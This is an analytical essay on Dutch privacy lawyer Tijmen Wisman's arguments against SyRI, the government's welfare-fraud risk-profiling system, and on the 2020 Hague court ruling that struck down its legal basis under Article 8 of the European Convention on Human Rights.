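# Tijmen Wisman's arguments against algorithmic risk profiling of welfare recipients

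## Wisman, the SyRI system and the court case

Tijmen Wisman is a Dutch privacy lawyer who argues that a government that links its data files to look for welfare fraud gains a power over ordinary citizens that the law does not adequately limit. In his view, such searches treat people as suspects before anyone has a reason to suspect them, and in the Netherlands they mainly affected poor neighbourhoods. He mainly criticised SyRI (System Risk Indication), a legal instrument for linking government data files. Dutch authorities used it to flag people for possible benefit, tax or labour-law violations until a court in The Hague struck down its legal basis in February 2020.

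SyRI was a form of risk profiling, which uses a set of characteristics to select people for closer investigation. In *The SyRI Victory* (2020), Wisman and Merel Hendrickx, a human rights lawyer who worked on the case, conceded that some profiling may serve legitimate purposes and that much depends on the agency's duties and safeguards. But they argued that as governments hold more data and better tools, they need clearer boundaries and have more to account for.

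Before turning to welfare data, Wisman worked in a different area of privacy law. He once worked for a Dutch platform on RFID, the radio tags that make objects traceable, and in 2010 he began a doctorate on connected devices that the European Union makes mandatory. His examples were the smart electricity meter and eCall, the system with which a car calls the emergency services after a crash. As with welfare data, citizens cannot simply refuse to hand over the data these devices collect. He defended the thesis in 2019, while the SyRI case was running. He had already written about "function creep", the gradual use of a system for purposes other than its original one, in a 2013 article.

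Wisman's staff page at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, *mr. Tijmen Wisman*, lists him in late November 2026 as an assistant professor of internet law and, since January 2021, a board member of Platform Burgerrechten (formerly Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten, here "the Platform"), the civil rights group that led the case against SyRI. He chaired the Platform during the case, but the staff page does not give him that title now. According to his speaker's biography at CPDP, a privacy and data protection conference, he helped write the legal argument and the summons against SyRI. The summons was the joint document of all the claimants, and two lawyers, Anton Ekker and Douwe Linders, argued the case.

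### How SyRI worked

Dutch authorities were linking files long before SyRI had a legal basis. The most detailed public account is the English text of the judgment, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). It begins in 2003, when the bodies that fight benefit fraud, tax fraud and illegal employment agreed to send out joint intervention teams. A project called Waterproof followed two years later. In 65 municipalities, officials compared the records of people on social assistance with water companies' consumption figures to find out who really lived where. After the data protection authority criticised the project, the investigators built a closed environment, the "black box", in which they linked files and developed risk profiles until 2010. An amendment to the act on the organisation of work and income (the SUWI Act) gave SyRI a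 legal basis from 1 January 2014, and a decree of September 2014 set out the details.

Under those rules, a project started when two or more authorities formed an alliance and asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to apply SyRI. Municipalities, the two main benefit agencies, the tax administration, the immigration service and the ministry's own inspectorate could take part. The request had to state the project's goal and length, the data each partner would supply, and the risk model, which was the predetermined set of indicators the system would check the linked data against. Each partner judged for itself whether its data were necessary and whether the possible harm to people was proportionate. The LSI (the National Intervention Teams Steering Group, in which Dutch authorities coordinate joint fraud investigations) then advised the minister, who set the start date.

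The decree allowed the authorities to use 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, debts, pensions, benefits, housing, permits, fines, education funding, and the duty of some immigrants to follow an integration programme. The only health insurance data they could use was whether someone was insured.

A foundation, the Inlichtingenbureau (Benefits Intelligence Agency), pooled and linked the files. It replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes, and a separate key file recorded which code belonged to whom. Software then compared the pooled data with the risk model. The state told the court that each indicator carried points, with less probable indicators carrying more, and that a total below a fixed cut-off produced no "potential hit".

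The state kept the actual indicators secret. The parliamentary papers give a few examples, such as a bank balance that grows exponentially within a year, a person who has several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registers a number of vehicles in a short time, and two benefit recipients who register at different addresses but live together. The last example is closer to the offence itself than to an indicator of it, and it leaves open which data would have revealed that the couple lived together, whereas Waterproof used their water consumption.

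Up to this point the process was automatic. The foundation then used the key file to turn the potential hits back into names and addresses, sent them to the minister, and had four weeks to destroy its remaining project files. Analysts at the inspectorate reviewed the hits and decided which deserved investigation. This included removing false positives, people the system had flagged who had done nothing wrong. If the analysts dropped someone, that person's data had to be deleted within four weeks of the end of the analysis. For the others, the minister sent the participating authorities a risk report, a notice that a person or organisation is worth investigating. Police and prosecutors could also ask for these reports, although they could not request a project or supply data to it.

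A risk report was not a penalty, and no authority could base an enforcement decision on it alone. But the minister kept it in a register for up to two years, and the authorities had to report back on the outcome so that the inspectorate could adjust the model.

Residents heard little about SyRI projects. The minister had to announce each project in the Government Gazette. Municipalities could also send residents a model letter that named the participating bodies and explained the check. People in the Rotterdam neighbourhoods of Bloemhof and Hillesluis received one, but no law required it. Nobody had to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report about them existed. People who knew about the register could ask whether they were in it, but it had no entries for those whom SyRI had checked and not flagged. People who did not ask would first learn of a report through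 an investigation, if one followed.

### Where the authorities used it

Between 2008 and 2014 the authorities carried out 160 intervention-team projects under the LSI, and used SyRI or its precursors in 22 of them. They completed 21 of these, 19 of which followed a "neighbourhood-oriented approach", in which a team investigated addresses in one part of a town. The minister presented this as partly a social policy, because the projects were supposed to improve living conditions and the teams also offered help to people who avoid care.

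With the legal basis in place, five more projects followed from 2015:

- G.A.L.O.P. II, apparently in Eindhoven
- a project on address fraud in the Afrikaander neighbourhood of Rotterdam
- "vulnerable neighbourhoods" in Capelle aan den IJssel
- Bloemhof and Hillesluis in Rotterdam
- Schalkwijk in Haarlem

The last three have the Dutch abbreviation for the neighbourhood approach in their official names, almost certainly because the inspectorate had validated only one risk model, the one for neighbourhoods.

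*Profiling the Poor in the Dutch Welfare State* (2019), a report on the court hearing by the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, describes how the judges pressed the state's lawyer on why the authorities had chosen these neighbourhoods. The lawyer had to admit that they usually had no specific evidence of more fraud there. They considered it enough that more people there lived on benefits. Christiaan van Veen, who wrote the report, had worked on a submission to the court against SyRI and was not a neutral observer. Still, the judgment records that the state itself confirmed it had applied SyRI only in "problem districts".

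In June 2019 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* obtained internal evaluations of the five projects. According to *Court hearing in case against System Risk Indication (SyRI)*, a statement by Privacy First, one of the claimants, the projects had not led to a single fraudster. Privacy First attributes this to flawed analyses, agencies' lack of time and staff, and disagreement within the government. Only the flawed analyses count directly against the method, because even a good list of names will catch no one if nobody has time to follow it up.

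### What Article 8 requires

The central question in the case was whether SyRI complied with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and allows a state to interfere with it only under several conditions. Both sides accepted that SyRI interfered with private life, but they disagreed about whether the interference met those conditions.

The interference must first have a basis in law. People must be able to find the rule, and it must be foreseeable, meaning precise enough for citizens to know when and how the state may interfere with their rights. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, a 2008 case about police files of fingerprints and DNA, the European Court of Human Rights called for clear and detailed rules on matters such as how long the authorities keep data, whom they give access and when they destroy the data. The law itself has to regulate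 more when the interference is more serious.

The interference must also serve one of the aims listed in Article 8, which include public safety, the prevention of crime and the economic wellbeing of the country. Fighting benefit fraud fits the last of these fairly easily.

Finally, the interference must be "necessary in a democratic society". This means that it must meet a pressing social need, the harm to private life must be proportionate to the benefit, and the state may not use a more intrusive measure where a less intrusive one would do. A clear law can still fail this test because it goes too far or gives people too little protection against misuse. National authorities have some room for their own judgment, so a court will not simply replace their view of the problem with its own. The claimants also invoked European data protection law and the right to a fair trial, but they confirmed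 at the hearing that Article 8 was the centre of their case.

### From the law to the judgment

Wisman and Hendrickx point out that no member of either house of parliament voted against SyRI, although the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, had both raised serious objections. The Council found it hard to think of any personal data that the list of categories left out. Campaigners place the vote in 2014, but the amending act dates from October 2013. The Council dates its own opinion to 2014, so it was probably commenting on the decree, which contains the list, and not on the act that parliament had already passed. Either way, parliament paid little attention. Van Veen, in OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, mentions that several legislators had trouble recalling their part in it when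 a newspaper asked them years later.

The Platform explored a legal challenge with the litigation project of the NJCM, the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists. A request under the freedom of information act produced almost no information. According to Privacy First's *State sued over risk profiling of citizens*, the ministry's reason was that calculating citizens would learn what to look out for when committing fraud. In January 2018 the groups announced their lawsuit and launched a public campaign called *Bij voorbaat verdacht* ("suspect in advance"). The summons followed on 27 March.

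The coalition behind the case consisted of the Platform, the NJCM, Privacy First, a foundation that defends the privacy of psychotherapists' clients, the national council of benefit clients, and the writers Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari. One of the claimants appeared on a popular talk show, which helped bring the case to the attention of FNV, the largest Dutch trade union. FNV joined in July 2018, and the court ruled on its admission that September.

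Van Veen describes the original complaint as a fairly mainstream privacy action, and the first announcements were mostly about secret algorithms and the state's hold on information. The case changed with the involvement of the union FNV, which had members in the Rotterdam neighbourhoods that SyRI was screening. FNV handed out flyers and organised a meeting there, and residents protested that they felt insulted. In July 2019 the city's mayor, Ahmed Aboutaleb, stopped the project. Privacy First reported that the ministry wanted to use police and healthcare data and the city did not, while the coalition later cited doubts about the legal basis. The two explanations are compatible, because the SyRI rules did not allow the police to supply data.

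In October 2019 Philip Alston, then the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, sent the court a submission. He had learned of the case that February at a meeting of the Digital Freedom Fund, which supported the litigation. He objected that SyRI made whole neighbourhoods suspect while people in better-off areas faced no such scrutiny. He compares this to "inspectors knocking on every door in a certain area" in DutchNews.nl's *UN rapporteur criticises Dutch system to identify social security fraud* (2019). The comparison conveys the scale of the search but is less exact about its content, because an inspector at the door sees new things, while SyRI recombined data the authorities already had. The state stressed this difference at the hearing on 29 October. Alston's submission also made a point that is harder to answer, which is that similar systems for finding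 tax fraud among people with middle and higher incomes had met fierce opposition in the Netherlands and quickly disappeared.

On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the provisions on SyRI violated Article 8 and had no binding effect. In Privacy First's *SyRI algorithm system banned after court ruling*, Wisman said on behalf of the Platform that the claimants had won on all the major points of principle. This was a generous reading, since the court had left several of their arguments undecided. On 23 April, the responsible state secretary, Tamara van Ark, announced that she would not appeal and that she intended to keep exploring the use of risk models in social security.

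## Wisman's case against profiling citizens without suspicion

Wisman speaks for himself in an interview that the Asser Institute (2020), a research institute for international law in The Hague, published the day before the SyRI judgment. He also signed two responses to government consultations for the Platform. Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten's *Advies conceptwetsvoorstel Gegevensverwerking door Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2018) deals with a draft of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act (WGS), a bill that covered much more than welfare. The draft allowed public bodies and private companies to pool personal data for almost any weighty public purpose, including the prosecution of crime. Criticisms of the draft also apply to SyRI where the two designs match, as they do on file linking, secret models and registers of risk reports.

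The other response, from Platform Burgerrechten, is about a plan to use profiles to find wrong addresses in the population register. Wisman did not date it, but *Reactie concept Besluit BRP-Adreskwaliteit* (2021), which the bailiffs' association KBvG contributed to the same consultation, is dated 1 June 2021, so his is probably from around then.

### Searching without a reason

Investigators normally need a reason to go through someone's affairs, and the reason has to concern that person. The Platform pointed out in 2018 that Article 8 has the same structure, because it prohibits interference with private life but allows exceptions. When an authority systematically links the files of whole groups, interference becomes the rule rather than the exception. Most of the people whose files it searches are innocent, and the Platform concluded that this puts the presumption of innocence at risk.

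It also proposed a test: a citizen should be able to ask "Why me?", and the law should make clear under what circumstances the state may turn its attention to someone. The only answer available to a Bloemhof resident whose data went into SyRI was that they lived at a particular address.

The best support for this argument is an August 2017 welfare enforcement ruling by the Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for social security cases. The case concerned municipal investigators who systematically observe benefit recipients with technical devices. The court held that a general provision in the welfare act was not a sufficient basis for this. It took as its model the rules of criminal procedure, under which a prosecutor's order must name the offence, describe the suspect as precisely as possible and give the facts behind the suspicion. The Platform argued that linked files can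 give a far more intrusive picture than such observation. If that is right, searching thousands of people's files seems to need at least as much justification as watching one house.

The Platform used the smart electricity meter, which Wisman knew from his doctoral research, as an example of how harmless data can become revealing when combined. The meter takes 96 readings a day. One day's readings show little, but a month's readings give a detailed picture of a household and may even reveal its religion.

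The drafters of the WGS answered the charge that they were making suspects of innocent people. They wrote that a list of people with a raised risk does not yet create a formal suspicion, certainly not when the software has found only correlations, and that investigators would still need concrete facts about the person. Officials still take this position. *Risicoprofilering* (2025), a technical briefing for the Dutch parliament, defines risk profiling as selection by general criteria without specific information about offences or offenders, and adds that a match is not a suspicion in the legal sense.

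The Platform replied that the drafters' wording did not rule out that a list based on causal links could amount to a suspicion. It argued that the linked data already take the place of the facts and circumstances that investigators are supposed to find. It added that nobody had explained how a formal suspicion differs from a data-based case that a particular person has committed a particular offence. It also worried that police and prosecutors would receive results before any suspicion existed, and so bypass the protections that the Code of Criminal Procedure attaches to suspicion.

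A suspicion, though, rests on facts about one person, while a match with a profile rests on what tends to be true of people who resemble them. The Platform relied on this difference in 2021, when it objected that profiles show only correlations. The two positions are compatible if the complaint is that the state treats people as suspects on evidence too weak to make them suspects. SyRI partly fits that description, because a risk report could start an investigation of a named person but could not by itself support a penalty. In law, the presumption of innocence mainly protects people charged with an offence, so the Platform was extending it to an earlier stage. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) also counts the presumption of innocence among the rights that risk profiling harms.

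### Poor neighbourhoods

Wisman writes less about discrimination than about his other arguments. The 2018 response contains only one sentence on the subject, which is that profiles can discriminate and the actions that follow, such as a home visit, can stigmatise. He and Hendrickx later added that the authorities used SyRI mainly in poor neighbourhoods, where everyone became the target of an invasive search.

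For this to be discrimination, the unequal treatment must also lack a good justification. The state had chosen these areas because more people there lived on benefits. Their streets therefore probably contain more benefit fraud, but that does not make any one recipient more likely to cheat than a recipient in a richer district. Selecting by area also tends to confirm itself. As Vervloesem (2020) notes in *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*, a government that searches only the districts it already considers high-risk will find its high-risk citizens there. He also puts Dutch welfare fraud at an estimated 150 million euros a year and the loss to tax fraud at 22 billion. Both are rough estimates, but the gap is so large that the choice to target welfare recipients needs explaining.

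The indicators can discriminate as well. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* describes documents from other LSI neighbourhood projects, some of which continued after the SyRI ruling. The risk indicators listed in them included a partner living abroad and, for single mothers, the birth of a child while on benefits. A mother of three in Zaandam told the journalists that inspectors had gone through the family's laundry, checked the electricity meter and asked whether her husband was having an affair. This is a single anonymous account from an LSI project rather than a SyRI one, but it shows what Wisman means by a stigmatising visit. Such a visit does harm whether or not the inspectors find anything.

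The *Voortgangsrapportage principes voor profilering* (2026), a progress report by a Dutch state commission (the Staatscommissie), supports the general point. The commission found that the chosen variables easily lead to direct or indirect discrimination, and that the same groups are very often profiled repeatedly. Wisman's own texts contain no comparable evidence about the SyRI model, which would have been hard to get while the state kept the indicators secret.

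### Flags that people cannot contest

Someone who does not know why the system flagged them cannot show that it was wrong. Vervloesem gives the example of low water consumption, which the state put forward in the SyRI case. It may mean that a benefit recipient lives with someone else at another address, but it may also mean that the person uses rainwater, lives frugally or has a broken meter. The person could easily explain any of these innocent reasons to an official if they knew that water was the issue.

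The Platform connected this to equality of arms, the part of the right to a fair trial that requires each side to have a reasonable chance to present its case. It relied on a 2017 ruling in which the highest general administrative court found that nobody could inspect or check the choices, data and assumptions in a government system for nitrogen deposition, and that this could disadvantage people who challenged decisions based on it. The Platform argued that secret algorithms about citizens raise the same problem. The parallel is close when a decision rests on the software's output, but weaker for SyRI, because an authority had to investigate first and base its decision on what it found.

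But a person can be worse off even without a decision they can appeal. The Platform regarded registers of risk reports as blacklists, and cited a 2007 ruling that the criteria for blacklisting someone must be clear enough to prevent arbitrariness. Under the draft WGS, people who asked whether they were in the register would apparently be told only yes or no, without reasons.

In 2021 the Platform argued that governments' usual defence of secrecy, that fraudsters would learn what to avoid, did not fit the address profiles. These were meant to find any wrong registration, including accidental ones. People with an honest error in their records have as much interest in correcting it as the state has, and telling them about it reveals nothing that would help a fraudster. Yet under the draft, the signals would go to the municipality, and no one was required to inform the resident.

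### Power over pooled data

Wisman does not think secrecy is the root of the problem. He told Vervloesem that a more transparent SyRI would still leave the state knowing far more about citizens than they know about it, and that people will stop giving information to a government that can use it against them in every possible way. In the Asser interview he said, "Privacy is not the main issue". He believed the rule of law and the security of individuals were at stake because the SyRI legislation did not meaningfully limit what the executive could do.

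People give data to each state body separately, usually because they have to. They tell the tax office about their income, the municipality about their housing and a benefit agency about their household. Each body has a little information and limited powers to act on it. The Platform observed that these powers are normally no danger to someone who has done nothing wrong, but become dangerous when the bodies combine their information.

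Purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be reused for an incompatible one, is supposed to prevent this. The Platform argued that other protections depend on it. Data minimisation, for instance, requires an authority to use no more data than it needs, and nobody can say how much it needs until the purpose is clear. The Platform cited the SUWI Act, the legal basis for SyRI, as an example of purposes too broad to limit how data is used. The act covers unlawful use of public money in social security and income-related schemes, tax and contribution fraud, and breaches of labour law.

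Wisman objected that under SyRI the administration had wide freedom to choose its data and could analyse them with secret models, which he compared to the methods of intelligence agencies. He said he knew of no comparable expansion of executive power. In May 2020 he made a similar objection to the WGS, warning in Privacy First's *SyRI coalition exhorts cabinet* that the bill would let authorities use data against citizens "without suspicion or concrete cause".

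The address profiles were a more modest instrument, but Wisman's objections to them show more clearly how he thinks such powers grow. In the 2021 response he objected that the minister could add new categories of data and new selection factors almost without limit, and that the draft had no clear rule on when to delete the results. He recalled that the tax administration had labelled innocent parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and that lists of these parents had ended up with municipalities.

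Members of parliament raised the Platform's response with the state secretary, whose answers appear in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2022). She wrote that the profiles were simple decision rules drawn up by people. One selected addresses where someone had reported at least three moves in two years. A ministerial regulation would list every profile and every type of data, which is far more openness than SyRI offered. She set the retention period at 20 years, including for people whom no municipality had investigated, so that they could find out long afterwards what had happened to their data. That is a coherent reason for keeping a log, but it does little for someone who fears that the list itself will be shared. The government adopted the decree in 2023, according to the Staatsblad (2023), the official gazette for legislation.

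### Why he thinks SyRI fails Article 8

In the Asser interview Wisman named three requirements of Article 8 that SyRI did not meet: foreseeability, necessity and proportionality.

On foreseeability, he pointed to the broad purposes and the 17 categories of data, most of which had no further restriction. Citizens had no transparent way of knowing how the authorities used their data. The 2018 response contains a stricter test, which the Platform took from the coalition's summons against SyRI. According to the European Court of Human Rights, a law on covert surveillance must specify which activities can lead to it, whom it can affect, how long it may last, how officials may examine and store the data, what precautions apply to sharing and when the data must be deleted. SyRI's rules did set deletion periods, but they were weakest on the first two requirements, because any adult in a selected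 area could be included in a project without having done anything in particular. The test applies in full only if SyRI counts as covert surveillance, which the state would not accept.

Wisman treated necessity and proportionality together. He said that in some cases on automated data processing, the European Court requires a reason for collecting the data and in principle does not accept the processing of data on people with no link to an offence. The exceptions typically concern national security. Taken literally, this principle would rule out much of a benefit agency's daily work, since the agency has to process honest claimants' data to pay them. His argument is stronger if limited to searches for offences.

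In 2018 the Platform also criticised how the drafters of the WGS had interpreted necessity. The European Court has held that "necessary" is a stricter standard than "useful", "reasonable" or "desirable". The drafters had tied necessity to one authority's need for data that another holds. An agency can nearly always name data it would like to have, so on that reading the test would exclude very little. The Platform also complained that the drafters had not explained why existing powers fell short.

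Wisman could add that, according to newspapers, SyRI had produced no useful results, which makes it hard to call necessary. But Vervloesem reports that the authorities carried out only two of the five projects and cancelled the others, so there is little evidence about what the method could have found.

### Wrong flags and honest mistakes

Wisman wrote for the Platform in 2021 that meeting a profile shows only that certain phenomena tend to occur together, not whether one causes the other. He concluded that false positives are very likely. That conclusion needs another premise, because a correlation can be strong enough to predict well without any causal link. A moderately accurate model produces large numbers of false positives when it is applied to a population in which few people have done anything wrong.

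Suppose, as an invented example, that a neighbourhood has 10,000 residents, 200 of whom have an irregularity in their benefits. A model flags 140 of these 200 and 5% of the other 9,800.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregularity | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Nothing wrong | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 630 | 9,370 | 10,000 |

Of the 630 people on the list, 490 (78%) have done nothing wrong, even though the model clears 95% of innocent residents. If twice as many residents had an irregularity and the error rates stayed the same, 63% of the people on the list would be innocent.

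The best argument for profiling comes from the same numbers. If officials picked 630 residents at random, they would find about 13 irregularities, compared with 140 using the model. The Dutch government made this argument for its address profiles, saying that targeted selection spares people unnecessary home visits. It also used a hit rate of 50% as a guideline for keeping a profile, so it accepted that up to half of the signals might lead to no correction. The harm from wrongly flagging people depends on what happens to them once they are on the list. In SyRI, analysts were supposed to remove false positives before any risk report went out.

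The Platform's example of false positives was the US state of Michigan, where, it wrote, thousands of people lost their benefits and 93% of the cases were mistakes. The figure is genuine but covers only some of the cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state's automated system for unemployment benefits flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Reviewers examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) adds that the computer had decided these cases alone.

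The final review came out in August 2017, more than a year before the Platform cited the 93%. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives a reversal rate of 85% for 40,195 cases that the computer had decided alone and 44% for 22,589 cases that it had passed on to an investigator, or about 70% overall. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes the resulting wage seizures, lost homes and bankruptcies, and a settlement of 20 million dollars in January 2024 for about 3,000 people.

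The 93% is a poor guide to what SyRI would have done, because Michigan's computer issued findings of fraud and SyRI could not. The 44% is more relevant, because it suggests that officials who receive a case from a computer may go along with it far too often. Some of the errors also came from the data. In May 2017, with that part of the review half finished, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals to cases in which the agency had averaged quarterly wage figures. Averaging can make someone who works for half a quarter and is unemployed for the rest appear to have earned wages while on benefits.

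According to the final review, people in most of the reversed cases had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone. In what may be his most original point, Wisman said in the Asser interview that whether a signal is correct "is not the main issue" if people who are unaware of any wrongdoing face punishment either way. He cited a letter in which the state secretary wrote that enforcement of social security law does not distinguish between intentional and unintentional offences. Under such enforcement, even a perfectly accurate model would lead to people being punished for a mistake on a form.

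A social worker in Rotterdam told Wisman that the neighbourhoods where SyRI was used once had a helpdesk for tax and benefit forms, which closed because of budget cuts. Wisman added that most of what the state calls fraud comes from people who do not know the rules or forget to report a change, or from the administration's own errors. He said this was known for a fact but gave no figure for the Netherlands. He objects here as much to the penalties as to the profiling, and a legislator could meet this objection by changing the penalties alone.

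### Checking at the gate

Wisman's alternative is to ask for the relevant data "at the gate", when people apply, instead of using a surveillance system afterwards. His example came from Carsten Herstel, a director-general at the ministry. In November 2019, Herstel collected the Big Brother Award that the digital rights group Bits of Freedom had given SyRI for the year's worst invasion of privacy. He told the audience that it was only logical for the government to get an alert when someone receives rent allowance for a house they own. Wisman agreed, but thought this could be done without SyRI. His colleague at the Platform, Ronald Huissen, explained to Vervloesem that the government already knows who owns which house and can check before it pays.

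Wisman wants data to stay with the body that collected them. Each organisation would log every consultation of the data, and citizens could easily read the logs and challenge what they found. The administration would exist to keep people from making mistakes.

An ownership check also links the data of people whom nobody suspects, so Wisman cannot be against all such linking. The check differs from the linking he opposes because the applicant knows about it, it establishes one fact on which the payment depends, and it reveals errors before there is anything to repay or punish. It works less well for later changes, such as when a recipient finds work or a partner moves in. Wisman lists changes that recipients forget to report among the main causes of error. Reminders and automatic notices could catch some of them, but only if agencies kept exchanging data after the application.

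Wisman and Hendrickx concede that some profiling may be legitimate, which limits how far the argument from innocence can go. Profiling by definition begins without specific information about the person, so a strict rule against searching people without suspicion would make all profiling illegitimate. The objections to vague purposes and secret criteria are compatible with the concession, since a legislator could narrow the purposes and publish the criteria.

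## The state's defence and what the court decided

The state argued in court that SyRI already had the limits its critics asked for. It began with social security, which both sides regarded as one of the pillars of Dutch society. The public pays for the system, and people will support it only if they trust that the money goes to those entitled to it. On this view, fraud not only takes public money but also weakens the solidarity that the system depends on.

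According to The Hague District Court, the state put social security fraud at 153 million euros and welfare fraud at between 500 million and one billion, with another 135 million in social damage. The coalition did not contest these sums. They are national totals, drawn partly from a 2013 report by the accounting firm PwC, so they don't show how much fraud SyRI could have found.

The state said that SyRI used a simple decision tree to compare facts the authorities already held. One of its examples was a person who receives social assistance as a single householder and a healthcare allowance for married couples. One of the two records must be wrong, and an official can see this without a theory about what kind of people commit fraud. The State Secretary for the Interior had told parliament that SyRI was not a self-learning system and emphatically did not predict whether someone could commit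 an offence.

If that description was complete, it answers much of Wisman's complaint about correlations, because a flag would then rest on facts about the person. But it fits poorly with the points system that the state also described. Finding a contradiction between two records does not require a cut-off score. Adding up points, with more points for less probable indicators, measures how unusual someone's circumstances are. Owning several lock-up garages, for example, does not contradict any record.

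The state also relied on safeguards such as the closed list of data, the coded names, the analysts' review and the deletion periods. Under this design, investigators would see only the names of residents whom the model had flagged. The state added that the Central Appeals Tribunal, whose 2017 ruling on observation the Platform often cited, had accepted in 2009 and 2010 that files could be linked to select cases for inspection.

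The state said it kept the model secret because people who knew the indicators would adapt their behaviour. Çapkurt and Schuurmans (2021), in *Komt een fraude-opsporingssysteem bij de rechter*, report that the minister gave the same answer to members of parliament and campaigners who asked for the algorithms. The worry is reasonable for a bank balance, since people can move money elsewhere. It is weaker for water consumption because, as Vervloesem remarks, someone who cheats to get a higher benefit will hardly leave the tap running. The worry also does little to explain why the state gave the judges no verifiable information about the model.

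### Speed checks and bank models

Shortly after the hearing, a columnist for the Dutch IT publication Computable criticised the campaign against SyRI for complaining that the system made everyone a suspect in advance. She wrote that average-speed checks on motorways treat every driver that way and nobody objects. She added that the bank ABN Amro had developed an algorithm to detect labour exploitation that also starts by suspecting everyone, and that she knew of no complaints about it.

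Wisman's arguments can be used to answer most of the comparison with speed checks. A driver who asks "Why me?" gets a full answer, because the cameras timed every car on that stretch and signs showed the limit. The cameras also measure the offence itself, whereas a risk model measures circumstances that may have nothing to do with an offence. A reader of the column made a similar point and added that most drivers choose their route, while people often cannot stay out of a government file. A motorway also carries people from every district, whereas the authorities used SyRI only in poor ones.

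The comparison does refute the broadest version of the campaign's slogan. If checking every driver is acceptable, then checking people without prior suspicion cannot be wrong in itself. The objection to SyRI must rest on something more specific, such as the secrecy, the range of data or the choice of neighbourhoods.

Banks are a harder case, because they do not publish their models and people can hardly live without an account. Another reader replied that banks do not use many kinds of data collected for other purposes, which is Wisman's point about purpose limitation. A bank also cannot stop someone's benefit. But once it passes its findings to the authorities, the difference shrinks, and Wisman's argument about pooled power would apply to the bank too. The Platform accepted this when it objected to private companies in the WGS.

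The columnist also defended profiling by age. The Netherlands invites women between 50 and 75 for breast cancer screening because most cases occur after 50, and she did not consider a distinction supported by statistics to be discrimination. But a screening invitation is for the woman's own benefit, while a risk report exposes a person to an investigation for the benefit of others. Showing statistically that a group has a higher risk also does not settle how much trouble its innocent members should have to put up with.

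### What the court was judging

The court first reduced the claimants to four organisations, supported by FNV. It declared the claims of the two writers inadmissible because the writers had shown no concrete link between their lives and SyRI. It was not enough that a project could later include their data. The court also excluded the national council of benefit clients because it had no legal personality.

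Dommering (2020), who annotated the judgment for the law reports *Nederlandse Jurisprudentie*, found it remarkable that a case about individual privacy went ahead without any individual who had suffered harm. Such a person was hard to find because nobody told people that SyRI had flagged them.

The two sides described SyRI very differently. The coalition's lawyers called it an untargeted dragnet that used data mining and deep learning, a technique in which software finds patterns in large amounts of data by itself. The court found that the law did not allow random collection, because the list of data, though long, was closed and the files were structured. Relying on what ministers had told parliament, it also accepted that the authorities were not using deep learning or data mining at the time, although the legislation left room for both. But the court could not verify the state's own description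 of SyRI, on which the state's best argument depended, because the state had chosen not to disclose the model or the indicators.

The court also rejected the comparison behind the coalition's strictest legal test. The coalition's lawyers had relied mainly on European rulings about mass and other interception in criminal or national security cases. The court held that SyRI was different and that these rulings could not directly guide its decision. It turned to *S. and Marper*, the case about police files, in which the European Court had written that a state claiming a pioneering role in new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance. The Netherlands claimed no such role with SyRI, but the Hague judges held it to the same responsibility.

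The Hague court also followed *S. and Marper* in leaving open whether the SyRI legislation was foreseeable. The European Court had likewise not decided whether the British law was precise enough, because the interference failed the necessity test anyway. Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021) criticise the Hague court's choice in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*. They argue that it gives the government's secrecy a form of legitimacy, because secrecy then looks like a defect that enough safeguards can repair.

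The coalition had more success arguing about the effects of a risk report. The court agreed with the state that a report was not meant to have legal consequences, but held that it still significantly affected a person's private life, partly because it was stored for two years and police and prosecutors could get access to it. Çapkurt and Schuurmans add a reason from legal psychology. People interpret evidence in light of what they learned first, so an official who starts from a fraud flag is less likely to look for innocent explanations.

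Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, generally prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal effects for people or affect them in a similarly significant way. The coalition argued that SyRI made such decisions, because merely removing false positives was not meaningful human intervention. The state denied this and added that SyRI met the conditions for an exception anyway. The court's finding that SyRI had a significant effect settled one part of the definition in the coalition's favour. The court considered the rest irrelevant to Article 8, so it did not decide whether the analysts' review counted as meaningful human intervention.

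### Whether SyRI was needed

The state won the argument about SyRI's purpose. Nobody disputed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, and the court agreed with the state that the government should use new technology for it. The coalition denied that there was a pressing social need, arguing that the state had not shown why it needed such a severe instrument and that the projects had produced nothing.

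The court considered the damage from fraud sufficient, given the room national authorities have to judge for themselves. It added that European case law does not require a state to show beforehand that an instrument works. Wisman's argument from the lack of results therefore failed at this stage. However, the court's answer is more convincing for a new law than for one that authorities had been applying since 2015.

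The coalition also failed to persuade the court with its argument that access "at the gate" was the real problem and that applicants should provide more proof. The court did not reject the idea, but held that the coalition had offered too few facts to show that such checks would achieve enough of SyRI's aim to remove the pressing need for it. Wisman's alternative does not cover changes after the application. But the judges did not return to checks at the gate when they considered whether a less intrusive measure would do.

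### Why the legislation failed

The court ruled against the state on whether the aim justified the intrusion. It acknowledged the safeguards but found that the legislation made SyRI insufficiently transparent and verifiable. The legislation did not specify which facts justified a conclusion of increased risk, what type of algorithm the model used or how the inspectorate analysed the hits. The state assured the judges that the inspectorate had validated the model and verified the indicators in practice, but they could not check that either.

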